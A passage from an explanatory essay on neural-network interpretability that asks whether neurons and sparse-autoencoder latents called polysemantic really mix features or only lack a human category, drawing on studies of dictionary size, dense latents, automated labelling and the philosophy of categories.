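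The paper's user test doesn't solve this problem. Eight people were shown groups of images and spotted the intruder, taken from another concept vector of the same neuron, every time. This shows that the groups look different, but people could also tell scuba divers from coral. The participants agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. One of the three experts in the group wanted "sinusoidal" instead of "curvy", which may reflect a specialist's vocabulary.

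### How a larger dictionary splits a category

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer. The smallest, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary with 4,096 latents, three responded to the same strings. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded some of the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

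The third base64 latent is a missing-category case among latents. It had a single meaning that nobody could see in the raw examples. The researchers found it only because they noticed a fragment that encoded six spaces in a row.

They call this process feature splitting. In one of their larger dictionaries, it produced more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. If being divisible made a neuron polysemantic, a neuron that fired on every "the" would have more than a hundred meanings.

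Some of these splits probably reflect distinctions in the model. "The" tends to come before different nouns in a physics text than in a mathematics text. Bricken and colleagues think the model may represent such combinations separately, because this allows sharper predictions than adding a general signal for "the" to a general signal for physics. But two distinct features can still be closely related, like features for left-facing and right-facing dog heads.

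The penalty on latent activations can also cause splits that don't exist in the network. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with a network that has three features for colours and three for shapes. A small dictionary might have one latent for each of the six. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". It then needs only one active latent per picture instead of two.

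The vertical-rails neuron could be split into several features in the same way. For example, a layer might have four neurons, one each for rails, cradles, buses and fire escapes. For a picture of a cradle with rails, the rails and cradle neurons would both output 1 and the others would output 0. Both dictionaries in the table reproduce these outputs perfectly.

| Latents in the dictionary | Active on a cradle with rails | Total activation | Latents that feed the rails neuron |
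|---|---|---|---|
| rails, cradle, bus, fire escape | rails (1), cradle (1) | 2 | rails |
| cradle with rails, bus with rails, fire escape with rails | cradle with rails (1.41) | 1.41 | all three |

The 1.41 is the square root of 2. The combined latent's direction has length 1 and points equally towards the two neurons, so it adds 0.71 to each per unit of activation and needs an activation of 1.41 to bring both up to 1. This total is lower than 2, so training would favour the second dictionary. A researcher who used that dictionary to explain the rails neuron would find three clean and apparently unrelated latents and conclude that the neuron was a mixture, even though in this invented layer it responds only to rails.

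The same effect complicates one of Gorton's examples. The autoencoder split one of InceptionV1's double curve detectors mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties. In these, the double-curve latent was weaker and the single-curve latents were stronger. One would expect this if the neuron mixes two features and the double-curve latent is an error. But a heavier penalty favours narrower latents, so it could also break up a double-curve feature that the network really has.

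### Are latents the basic units?

If a dictionary listed the network's true features, one could determine whether a neuron is polysemantic by checking which of them it responds to. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical, meaning that it is unique, complete, and made of units that can't be broken into smaller ones. They tested whether sparse autoencoders produce one.

To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some additions reduced the smaller autoencoder's error, so they carried information that it had lacked. One such latent fires on the phrase "make sure" and resembles nothing in the smallest dictionary. Other additions increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had. These latents worked only as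 replacements for existing ones. Some of them resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, as a blue-square latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To test whether latents can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with a much smaller dictionary of 2,304 latents, on the directions of the first one's 49,152 latents. It expressed each direction as a combination of about four parts on average. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E, and the latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

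The parts carry information about the latents. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, and the remaining variation could include whatever is specific to Einstein.

Few people would call Einstein a polysemantic concept just because he was both German and a scientist. But a list of the Einstein latent's parts, which include "electricity" and "words starting with a capital E", looks much like the descriptions that lead people to call a neuron polysemantic.

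Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives the one correct list of features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Until someone finds such units, the number of distinct features counted in a neuron depends partly on the dictionary. The case that a neuron mixes unrelated features is stronger if those features remain unrelated across dictionaries of different sizes and the network uses them for different purposes.

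### Latents that looked like errors

Some latents fire on so many tokens that researchers suspected they were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). The top examples for a dense latent usually suggest no theme. The latent that Ait Hou and Hwa interpreted as encoding word form would easily count as dense.

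Sun and colleagues first tested whether dense latents come from the autoencoder or from the model. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. An autoencoder trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents formed as before. The result held for two dictionary sizes. If dense latents were a side effect of the training method, they should have appeared after either removal.

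Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Someone who studied each latent separately would be trying to describe only half of that quantity's range.

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes.

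| Class | What the latents follow | Where they mostly occur |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Sentence and paragraph position in early layers, text position throughout |
| Context-binding | Whichever idea or topic is current in the text at hand | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which control how certain the model's predictions are | Last layers |
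| Alphabet | The first letter of the token about to come | Final layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| PCA | The direction in which the layer's activations vary most | Throughout |

An annotator who looked only at the text on which a latent fires would fail to identify several of these classes. An alphabet latent can fire on almost any word, because its firing depends on the word the model expects next. Of the 100 tokens that one such latent affected most, 98 began with R. Nullspace latents are also hard to interpret from tokens, but removing one of them caused a large change in the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly probability is spread over possible next tokens. Labels for these latents need to describe what they do to the model's output, which a list of topics or objects would not include.

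The meaningful-word latents resemble the vertical-rails neuron. Sun and colleagues tried to predict when these latents fire using separate parts of speech, and most of the categories did badly. When they merged five categories into "meaningful words", the merged category predicted many dense latents in early layers fairly well, scoring about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An annotator with only the five separate labels might have reported a mixture of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

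Context-binding latents are the hardest to classify. In one text, a pair of these latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Listed together, these topics look unrelated. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair works as a register that tracks which idea is current. When they raised one latent of a pair, the model's writing often moved towards the idea that latent had tracked in that text. A language model judging the results could usually tell which latent they had raised if it saw examples from the same text. For this pair, it found about 4% of the results unclear with examples from the same text and about 71% with examples from other texts.

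If Sun and colleagues are right, these latents have a constant function but no constant subject, and neither "monosemantic" nor "polysemantic" describes them well. The researchers admit they can't rule out a general property that is merely hard to describe.

They also explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found. For some latents in the PCA class, they understand the geometry but not the meaning. They suspect that some of the unexplained latents are noisy sums of rarer features. The removal experiment shows that dense latents reflect something in the model, but each unexplained one could still encode an unnamed category or a mixture.

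### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Another way to judge sparse autoencoders is by whether they help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. They compared simple classifiers trained on latents with classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Being able to choose either kind gave no consistent improvement over having only the activation-based classifiers, even when data was scarce or some of the labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues chose this kind of test because they couldn't check latents directly against the concepts a language model really uses, since nobody has a list of those concepts.

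Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept such results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. They think sparse autoencoders are most useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, whereas detecting basketball players requires already having the concept. In one project they describe, researchers trained an autoencoder on news headlines, picked out the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and described those latents in words. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, which included asking a language model for ideas.

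An annotator can easily check whether a puzzling neuron responds to vertical rails, but only after thinking of rails. A latent might supply the idea. For example, base64 latents showed Bricken and colleagues that their model distinguished encoded text from other encoded data, which they hadn't expected.

However, Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher couldn't have named the right concept in advance. The concept may be familiar, and they define a concept as something with a description in ordinary language. Their approach therefore suits categories like vertical rails, which nobody had thought to put on the list, better than categories that people have no words for. The latent doesn't have to be one of the network's true features, because once it has suggested a concept, researchers can label new examples for that concept and test the neuron on them directly.

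## Does the problem disappear when annotators can use any words?

If a latent suggests vertical rails, an annotator with a fixed list of labels can say so only if the right word is on the list. The obvious remedy is to drop the list. La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method partly does this by letting users type in any concept they suspect. Other researchers have let people or language models write whatever description they like. This makes much more of a network describable, but a person or program usually sorts the examples into groups before anyone describes them, and a bad sorting can make a single category look like several.

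### Clusters of words in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) tried both existing labels and free labelling on BERT, an early language model from Google. For each word in a sentence, every layer of BERT produces a list of activations that depends on the word and those around it. Dalvi and colleagues collected these lists for about 210,000 words of news text, leaving out frequent words and grammatical ones such as "the". They then grouped the words into 1,000 clusters by how similar their final-layer activations were.

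They first compared the clusters with existing label sets. A cluster matched a label if the label applied to at least 90% of its words. Parts of speech did best, matching 30% of the clusters, and patterns of capitalisation matched 23%. WordNet, a large database that organises English words by meaning, matched only 3.9%.

Three annotators then looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters, along with the sentences the words came from. They decided whether each cluster was meaningful and coined a label if no earlier one fitted. They judged 243 of the clusters (87.1%) meaningful and ended up with 174 labels, 152 of them about meaning. One cluster contained decimal numbers used in percentages, and another contained those used for sums of money.

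The 30% and 87.1% figures use different criteria, so the gap between them doesn't measure what the fixed labels miss. An existing label had to cover 90% of a cluster's words, while the annotators only had to find that the words shared some linguistic relation. A cluster could also match several label sets, so we can't add up the percentages to find how many clusters had no match. Even a matching label can describe a cluster poorly, as when two clusters of decimals both matched "cardinal number", which doesn't distinguish them.

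Another comparison in the study better isolates the effect of the labels. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad groups, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%. The clusters and the 90% rule stayed the same, so the increase came entirely from the labels. For example, a cluster of 60% singular nouns and 40% plural nouns would match neither narrow label, but it would match "noun".

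The annotators found no meaning in the remaining 13% of clusters. Dalvi and colleagues think it plausible that BERT learns relations that people can't comprehend. Some of these clusters could also be by-products of sorting every word into exactly 1,000 groups.

A cluster, like a latent, depends on the whole layer and not on any one neuron. The study is therefore good evidence that networks learn categories missing from standard lists, but it doesn't show that individual neurons encode them.

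### Language models as annotators

People can't describe every neuron in a large model by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to write a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having a language model use it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on new text, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. The descriptions could use any words, but each neuron got only one description.

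Newer methods write several descriptions per neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents one that works as follows.

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the neuron's activations.
2. Convert each excerpt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using a network trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.
3. Sort the excerpts into five clusters according to their embeddings.
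4. For each cluster, give a language model the 20 excerpts with the highest activations, mark the tokens on which the neuron fires most, and ask for a description of what they share.
5. Embed the five descriptions and measure how similar they are. Low similarity counts as polysemanticity.

The language model can use any words in step 4, but by then step 3 has determined which excerpts it reads together. Suppose a neuron fires on mentions of vertical rails in texts about nurseries, buses and fire safety. The embedding would probably put these texts in separate clusters. A language model that read only the nursery texts might write "baby furniture", and step 5 would classify the neuron as polysemantic. The embedding's measure of similarity can therefore make a neuron with one meaning look polysemantic, as the fixed list could.

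Step 4 can undo a bad sorting. For one neuron, the language model mentioned units of time in its descriptions of almost every cluster, so the neuron received a low polysemanticity score. This works when the shared property is obvious within each cluster.

The evidence that the five descriptions correspond to five meanings is mixed. To test a description, the researchers generated texts that fit it and checked whether the neuron fired more on these than on unrelated texts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the earlier method's single description. Picking the best of five inflates the result, since the best of the descriptions borrowed from other neurons scored 0.65, but that is still well below 0.85.

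The average over all five descriptions was 0.65 in GPT-2 XL and 0.52 in Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron with five real meanings should fire on texts about any of them. These low averages suggest that some of the meanings are artifacts of dividing every neuron's excerpts into five clusters, although the generated texts may also have been poor examples.

One of the co-authors labelled the clusters for six neurons without seeing the automatic descriptions, and rated how coherent each neuron seemed. The ratings agreed well with the automatic scores, but this didn't test the clustering either, because the person was given the same five clusters as the language model. For one neuron that both judged polysemantic, the person's labels included "separation" and "encryption", while the model's included "recollection" and "personal experiences". Two annotators can find different themes even when they see the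 same examples and can use any words.

*NeuronScope* embeds descriptions instead of texts. A language model first writes broad descriptions of what activates a neuron, then splits them into separate conditions. An embedding model groups similar conditions, and each group counts as one meaning. *NeuronScope* tested the 200 neurons that fired most often in each of several layers. The layer averages ranged from 2.2 to 2.5 meanings per neuron in two smaller models and from 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama 3.1 8B.

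Some of these meanings could easily belong to a single category. An earlier method described neuron 12085 in layer 5 of the Llama model as firing on the names of certain American cities, including Corvallis, Rolla, Stillwater and Orono, often in connection with a university. All four are college towns. *NeuronScope* lists three meanings for the neuron: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Each meaning includes the one before it, so they look more like three guesses at how broad one category is than three unrelated features.

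Neuron 2941 in the same layer also has three listed meanings: common words with altered spellings, strings of letters not based on any recognisable word, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. A person might call all of these odd spellings. *NeuronScope* treats the clear separation between the groups as evidence that the neuron has several meanings. But an embedding model can separate descriptions because their wording differs, whatever the neuron does.

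The paper's main results compare refined descriptions with unrefined ones, so they don't show whether three descriptions predict a neuron's firing better than a single good one. Researchers could test this with the same scoring method. If "American college towns" predicted the activations of neuron 12085 as well as the three descriptions together, the extra meanings would have added nothing.

A different embedding wouldn't solve every problem. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* acknowledges that its descriptions may miss complex syntactic structures and algorithmic concepts, because these are hard to put into ordinary language.

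### Measuring relatedness with an embedding

The SemanticLens method of Dreyer and colleagues includes a polysemanticity score for neurons in image networks that doesn't use words at all. They embed the image patches that most excite a neuron, sort them into two clusters, and add up the embeddings in each cluster to get two totals, *A* and *B*. The score is

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(*A*, *B*)

where cos(*A*, *B*) is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the totals point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A score near 0 means the two clusters are alike, and a score near 1 means the embedding treats them as unrelated.

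An invented embedding with only three numbers, one each for rails, cradles and buses, shows how much the result depends on the embedding. It represents a picture of a cradle with rails as (*r*, 1, 0) and a picture of a bus with rails as (*r*, 0, 1), where *r* is the weight it gives to rails. The cosine similarity between the two is *r*²/(1 + *r*²), so the polysemanticity score is 1/(1 + *r*²).

| Weight given to rails (*r*) | Polysemanticity score |
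|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 |

Every row uses the same pictures and the same neuron, which responds only to rails. Yet the score falls to a fifth of its highest value as the embedding gives more weight to rails. An embedding trained on captioned photographs would probably give rails little weight, because caption writers mention buses more often than the rails on them.

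Dreyer and colleagues note a version of this problem in their related measure, clarity, which is low when a concept is very abstract and its examples seem unrelated at first glance. They also describe how an embedding can make the opposite mistake. The stripes of a zebra and those of a striped fish are similar in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use a different feature for each kind of stripe. If one neuron responded to both features, an embedding that grouped all stripes together could hide a real mixture.

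A second formula for polysemanticity matched people's judgements less well than the first in a user study. Comparing formulas with people's judgements is a sensible way to find a score that reflects how neurons look to people. But if people call a neuron polysemantic because they lack the right category, a score that matches their judgements will be wrong in the same way.

### One word with several meanings

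Ait Hou and Hwa also compared pairs of sentences to measure how much more a shared word increases the overlap between their activations than a shared meaning does. Suppose the activations for two unrelated sentences have an overlap of *c*, sharing a word adds *w*, and sharing a meaning adds *m*.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | *c* + *w* + *m* | *c* + *w* |
| Different word | *c* + *m* | *c* |

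Ait Hou and Hwa take the overlap for the same word with different meanings, subtract the overlap for different words with the same meaning, and divide by the full range from the top left cell to the bottom right. With the values in the table, this ratio is

*R* = (*w* − *m*)/(*w* + *m*)

A positive *R* means that the word matters more than the meaning. In GPT-2, *R* fell from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Rearranging the formula gives *w*/*m* = (1 + *R*)/(1 − *R*), so sharing a word added about 6.5 times as much overlap as sharing a meaning in the first layer, and about 1.8 times as much in the last. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the average *R* was 0.45, which gives a ratio of about 2.6. These ratios are correct only if the two effects add together, and a check by Ait Hou and Hwa suggests that they roughly do.

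The high value in the first layer is unsurprising, because a language model starts with the same list of numbers for "bank" whichever sense the writer intended. *R* was already 0.71 for these lists before any layer had processed them. Later layers can use the rest of the sentence to determine which sense applies.

Ait Hou and Hwa called a neuron sense-blind if its activation was about the same for two senses of a word, and sense-selective if it differed greatly. A simple classifier that used only sense-selective neurons identified the right sense 91% of the time. One that used only sense-blind neurons managed 42%, which is near chance, but it could still identify the word about 85% of the time. When they fixed sense-selective neurons at their average values, GPT-2's own accuracy on word senses fell by 8 percentage points. Doing the same to sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point.

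This result partly follows from the selection method, because the researchers chose the sense-blind neurons for failing to separate senses. They therefore also searched for neurons that respond reliably to a particular word, without using any information about senses. About 67% of these neurons were sense-blind, and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

Their figure of 57% is the share of input pairs that have a word in common, not the share of flagged neurons that are word detectors. Suppose a neuron fires on ten sentences containing "bank" and ten containing "cell". These make 190 pairs, of which 90 (47%) share a word, even though the neuron responds to two unrelated words. Many of the flagged neurons could therefore be real mixtures, which helps explain why the adjusted score reclassified only about a tenth of them.

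It's debatable whether a neuron that fires on both senses of "bank" shows that the labels lack a category or that the neuron fails to represent meaning. On the first view, the neuron follows one rule and looks polysemantic only because the labels describe meanings, not words. On the second, it is part of a computation that has yet to separate the financial sense from the riverside one. Ait Hou and Hwa lean towards the second view, saying that such neurons probably encode a word before the model has determined its sense. But they also say that these neurons encode the word's form and shouldn't count as evidence of superposition.

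The neuron's firing pattern fits both views, which differ mainly over what later layers do with its signal. If some later layers use the signal for spelling or for repeating the word, there is good reason to treat the word as the neuron's category. If they only combine the signal with context to find the right sense, the neuron is better described as an early stage of representing the meaning.

On either view, this case differs from InceptionV1, which had already separated cars from dogs before combining them. An early layer may not have separated the senses of "bank". If so, the neuron isn't mixing two features that the network represents, and calling it polysemantic is wrong even under the second view.

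The list of senses is also a label set. Ait Hou and Hwa used WordNet and picked pairs of senses that are far apart in its hierarchy. But a word's senses are often related in ways a hierarchy doesn't record. For instance, the foot of a person and the foot of a mountain are in different branches, though both are the lowest part of something. A neuron that fires on both might be responding to the word or to that shared meaning.

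Word-based categories also persist in sparse autoencoders. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on ambiguous words were sense-blind, and quadrupling the size of GPT-2's dictionary made little difference. Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether a latent's top-activating examples share a word. This takes seconds and requires no new vocabulary, but it only helps if annotators think to do it.

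### Common words that seem to have no theme

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured how much of a neuron's response falls outside the categories that an embedding can identify. Its main model has the same basic design as the smallest GPT-2. For each neuron, Oskin put different common tokens in the same position in a set of texts and recorded how strongly the neuron fired. Oskin then took the 40 tokens that excited the neuron most and checked which were similar in the model's token embedding, the table of numbers that represents each token when it enters the model.

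Typically, 11 of the 40 tokens were more similar to the others than expected by chance, and they supplied 28% of the neuron's response. An annotator who read such a list would find that some tokens shared a theme but most did not.

Oskin tested several explanations for this remainder in up to four models. Some of the tests covered 1,444 randomly chosen neurons.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
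|---|---|---|
| Noise | Compare the order of the tokens in two separate sets of texts | Mostly reproducible; 11–20% of neurons look like noise |
| Several distinct themes | Look for more than one grouping among the tokens' similarities | No neuron had more than one |
| Words that matter only in certain contexts | Measure how much the response varies between texts | It varied no more than for the coherent tokens |
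| Routine transfer of information between layers | Check whether neurons more involved in this have larger remainders | They didn't |
| Weights that training never changed | Compare the weights partway through training with the final ones | Every neuron's weights had changed |

A neuron's input is the sum of contributions from the token embedding and from components in earlier layers. For each token, Oskin then estimated whether the neuron's strongest excitation came from the embedding or from components one or two, three to five, or at least six layers back, and sorted the tokens accordingly.

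This usually divided a neuron's tokens into about four groups. Words in the same group shared a part of speech more often than words in random groups, and Oskin describes the groups as grammatical classes such as auxiliary verbs, words that open clauses, and numbers. But the words in each group were hardly any closer together in the token embedding than before the split, so the embedding didn't capture these classes. Anyone who has studied grammar could name auxiliary verbs after seeing them listed together, so the difficulty was finding the right way to sort the tokens.

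The evidence for this sorting is much weaker in Oskin's main model than in a variant with a different activation function. The method scored 0.584 at ranking the remainder's tokens above other tokens in the main model and 0.831 in the variant, where 0.5 is again chance. The groups are also untidy. One consists mainly of capitalised words that could open a sentence, such as "He", "We" and "This", but also contains "Zhang", "Pad" and the lower-case "com".

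Oskin drew the tokens from several hundred of the most common ones. A neuron that responds mainly to chess openings would probably have its strongest triggers left out, so its list would consist of weak responses to everyday words. The 72% that lacks a name is therefore a share of a neuron's response to common tokens, not of everything it does.

Oskin's conclusions also seem to conflict. Oskin describes the remainder as one thing in an appendix but divides it into about four grammatical groups in the main text. The test for distinct themes relies on similarities between tokens. If these similarities come from the token embedding, the test would miss grammatical groups, because the embedding doesn't capture them. In that case, the finding that no neuron had more than one theme is weak evidence against a mixture.

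A neuron that activates on pronouns, prepositions and auxiliary verbs might mix several features, or it might respond to grammatical words in general, much as some dense latents respond to a broad class of "meaningful words". We can't determine which is right from knowing which layers supply the signal for each group, because a network can build one category from several separate signals.

### Coining new words

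In all the cases so far, ordinary words were enough once somebody found the right way to group the examples. A category that nobody can express conveniently would be harder. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for such categories. They argue that successful words have a useful level of generality. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and a word that applied to everything would convey no information.

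They also think a new word would help researchers avoid reading human concepts into a network. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activation followed whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. A new word for what it tracks would be a reminder that this may differ from sentiment as people understand it. Someone who expects the neuron to follow human sentiment exactly might take every departure as evidence that it is polysemantic, when it may track one slightly different property.

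Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn new words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained it on example questions and answers. Each question ended with a request for the kind of answer the new word described, and the answers shared some property, such as being a single sentence. Training adjusted only the list of numbers representing the new word.

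They then asked Gemma what the word meant, replaced the word in new questions with Gemma's description of it or a synonym Gemma had suggested, and measured the effect. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

| Property of the answers | New word | Gemma's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
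| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven properties tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for every property except long text. Gemma's descriptions did nearly as well on average, which somewhat supports the view that people can express a new concept by combining existing words. Single words did much worse.

Gemma could follow the new word but couldn't explain it, even though the English phrase "use the word 'like' often" fully describes the property. A model's inability to describe something it has learned is therefore weak evidence that no description exists.

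Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call words like this, whose effect people wouldn't expect, machine-only synonyms. An annotator who saw "lack" grouped with "brief" might reasonably call the two words unrelated, although both models gave shorter answers when asked for a "lack" answer.

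These experiments don't yet show that a new word can name an unfamiliar category inside a network. The researchers chose all the properties in the table in advance, and all are familiar. They also used the new words to control a model's answers, not to describe its neurons. Researchers could adapt the method by training a new word on texts that strongly activate a puzzling neuron, then asking the model to explain the word.

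Even if this worked, it wouldn't show that the neuron had only one meaning. Someone could train a new word on examples about cats and examples about car fronts, and the model might learn to write about either when given the word. The word would then work, even though cats and car fronts are unrelated.

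## Can any mixture be redescribed as a single category?

Anyone can coin a word for "cats and car fronts", or for any other list of things, so a defender of the missing-category explanation never has to admit that a neuron is polysemantic.

The defender can also claim that the examples share some property nobody has noticed yet. No search could refute this, since a failed search may have missed the property. Because the claim is compatible with every possible result, it explains nothing about the neuron.

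The claim about vertical rails is better than this because Mu and Andreas would have had to withdraw it if the neuron had ignored park railings or fired on buses with no rails in view. The missing-category explanation can be tested once somebody names a category with members outside the original examples. But anyone defending that explanation still needs a standard for what counts as a category. Having a word in English can't be the standard, because the ordinary categories of one language can look like arbitrary lists in another.

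### Ordinary categories that look like lists

English speakers put a cassette *in* its case and a ring *on* a finger. Korean speakers can use one verb, *kkita*, for both because both are tight fits. They use other verbs for dropping an apple into a bowl or setting a cup on a table. *Learning to Express Motion Events in English and Korean* (Choi and Bowerman, 1991) found that children follow the pattern of their own language as early as 17 to 20 months.

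Suppose a neuron in a video network fired on tight-fitting actions, and an annotator had only the labels "put in" and "put on". The best formula would be "put in OR put on", which looks like a mixture. The formula would also match the neuron's firing poorly, as in the vertical-rails example, because the neuron wouldn't fire on the apple or the cup.

Korean speakers have a verb for this category, but the category doesn't depend on having a word for it. In *Conceptual Precursors to Language*, Hespos and Spelke (2004) tested five-month-old babies from English-speaking homes. They showed each baby one kind of fit, tight or loose, until the baby lost interest, and then showed both kinds. The babies looked longer at the new kind, so they had noticed the difference. Korean-speaking adults also divided the actions this way, but English-speaking adults did not. Hespos and Spelke connect the babies'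 sensitivity to an understanding of how objects move, which other animals share.

Colour is a simpler case. Many languages have one word for blue and green, such as Vietnamese *xanh*. One hypothetical neuron fires on every hue from green through turquoise to blue, while another mixes two separate features, typical green and typical blue. A program with English colour labels would describe both neurons as "blue OR green". Turquoise should excite the first neuron fully but the second only weakly, unless the second neuron's two features are broad enough to overlap.

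The members of a category don't have to look alike. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad Hoc Categories*, studied categories that people make up to serve a goal, such as things to save from a burning house. Children, pets and photograph albums all belong to that category but have little else in common. People's memory links between these categories and their members were much weaker than for everyday categories such as fruit. But people could rank the members from typical to untypical just as clearly, and Barsalou suggests that comparing the members of any category produces such a ranking.

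If people can rank examples of almost anything, then being able to rank images by how well they fit a neuron's proposed theme is poor evidence that the theme is real. This doubt applies less to the curve detectors, because their ranking came from the neuron's activation and Cammarata sorted the images without seeing the activations.

### What makes a category more than a list?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known example of a bad category in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman calls "green" *projectible*,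 meaning that observed cases give a reason to expect the same of new ones.

Goodman argues that the "or" in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject it, because whether a definition needs an "or" depends on the words one starts with. He defines "bleen", the reverse of "grue", to cover things examined before the date that are blue and all other things that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "examined before the date and grue, or otherwise bleen". An "or" in a neuron's description therefore doesn't show that the neuron is a mixture.

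Goodman's answer is that "green" is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many more predictions than "grue". This standard is awkward to apply to neurons, because a category nobody has named has no record of use. Goodman did let new terms inherit entrenchment from related ones, which would help "vertical rails". One could also use the network's record of prediction instead of ours, since training keeps whatever has helped the network predict, but that goes beyond what Goodman proposed.

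In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W. V. Quine ties projectibility to similarity. "Green" is projectible because green things form a kind, a group of similar things. Natural selection has given people a rough innate sense of similarity, which science then corrects. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than a kangaroo, but biologists group it with the kangaroo.

Similarity can differ between a person and a network, just as it can between a layman and a biologist. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) measures how similar a neuron's examples are using the language model's own representations and weights, to avoid imposing outside structure. This method doesn't depend on the annotator's vocabulary, but someone still has to choose which of the network's representations to compare.

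In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*, Murphy and Medin (1985) argue that similarity is too loose to explain what holds a category together. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, share endless properties, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms. Murphy and Medin think a category holds together when people have an explanation that connects its members. If a man jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, we might class him as drunk because that would explain the jump, even though jumping into pools isn't part of anyone's idea of drunkenness.

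A comment on Lawrence Chan's forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) gives an example of how a missing explanation could mislead an annotator. A network monitors a physical system, and one of its signals tracks entropy, roughly the number of microscopic arrangements the system could be in. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics sees the signal rise both when the system warms up and when two separate gases mix, and concludes that the signal is polysemantic. The researcher can describe both events but lacks the theory that explains them as increases in entropy.

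In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Peter Gärdenfors treats qualities such as hue and brightness as dimensions of a space. He proposes that a natural property is a *convex* region of that space, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. A category combining blue and green meets this standard because it includes the turquoise between them, but one combining red and green fails if yellow lies between them and is excluded.

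The four accounts give these results for the two neurons.

| Standard | Cat-and-car neuron | Vertical-rails neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Projectibility (Goodman) | Fails: a response to cats is no reason to expect one to cars | Passes: a response to cradles and buses is a reason to expect one to park railings |
| Similarity (Quine) | Fails: a cat is more like a dog than like a car | Passes for visual patterns, but fails for whole objects, since a cradle is more like a bed than like a bus |
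| Explanation (Murphy and Medin) | Fails: nobody has an explanation that connects the two | Unclear: rails stop people falling from cradles and fire escapes, but other vertical bars have other purposes |
| Convexity (Gärdenfors) | Probably fails: a shape halfway between a cat and a car should excite it less | Passes, if bars of intermediate width and spacing also excite it |

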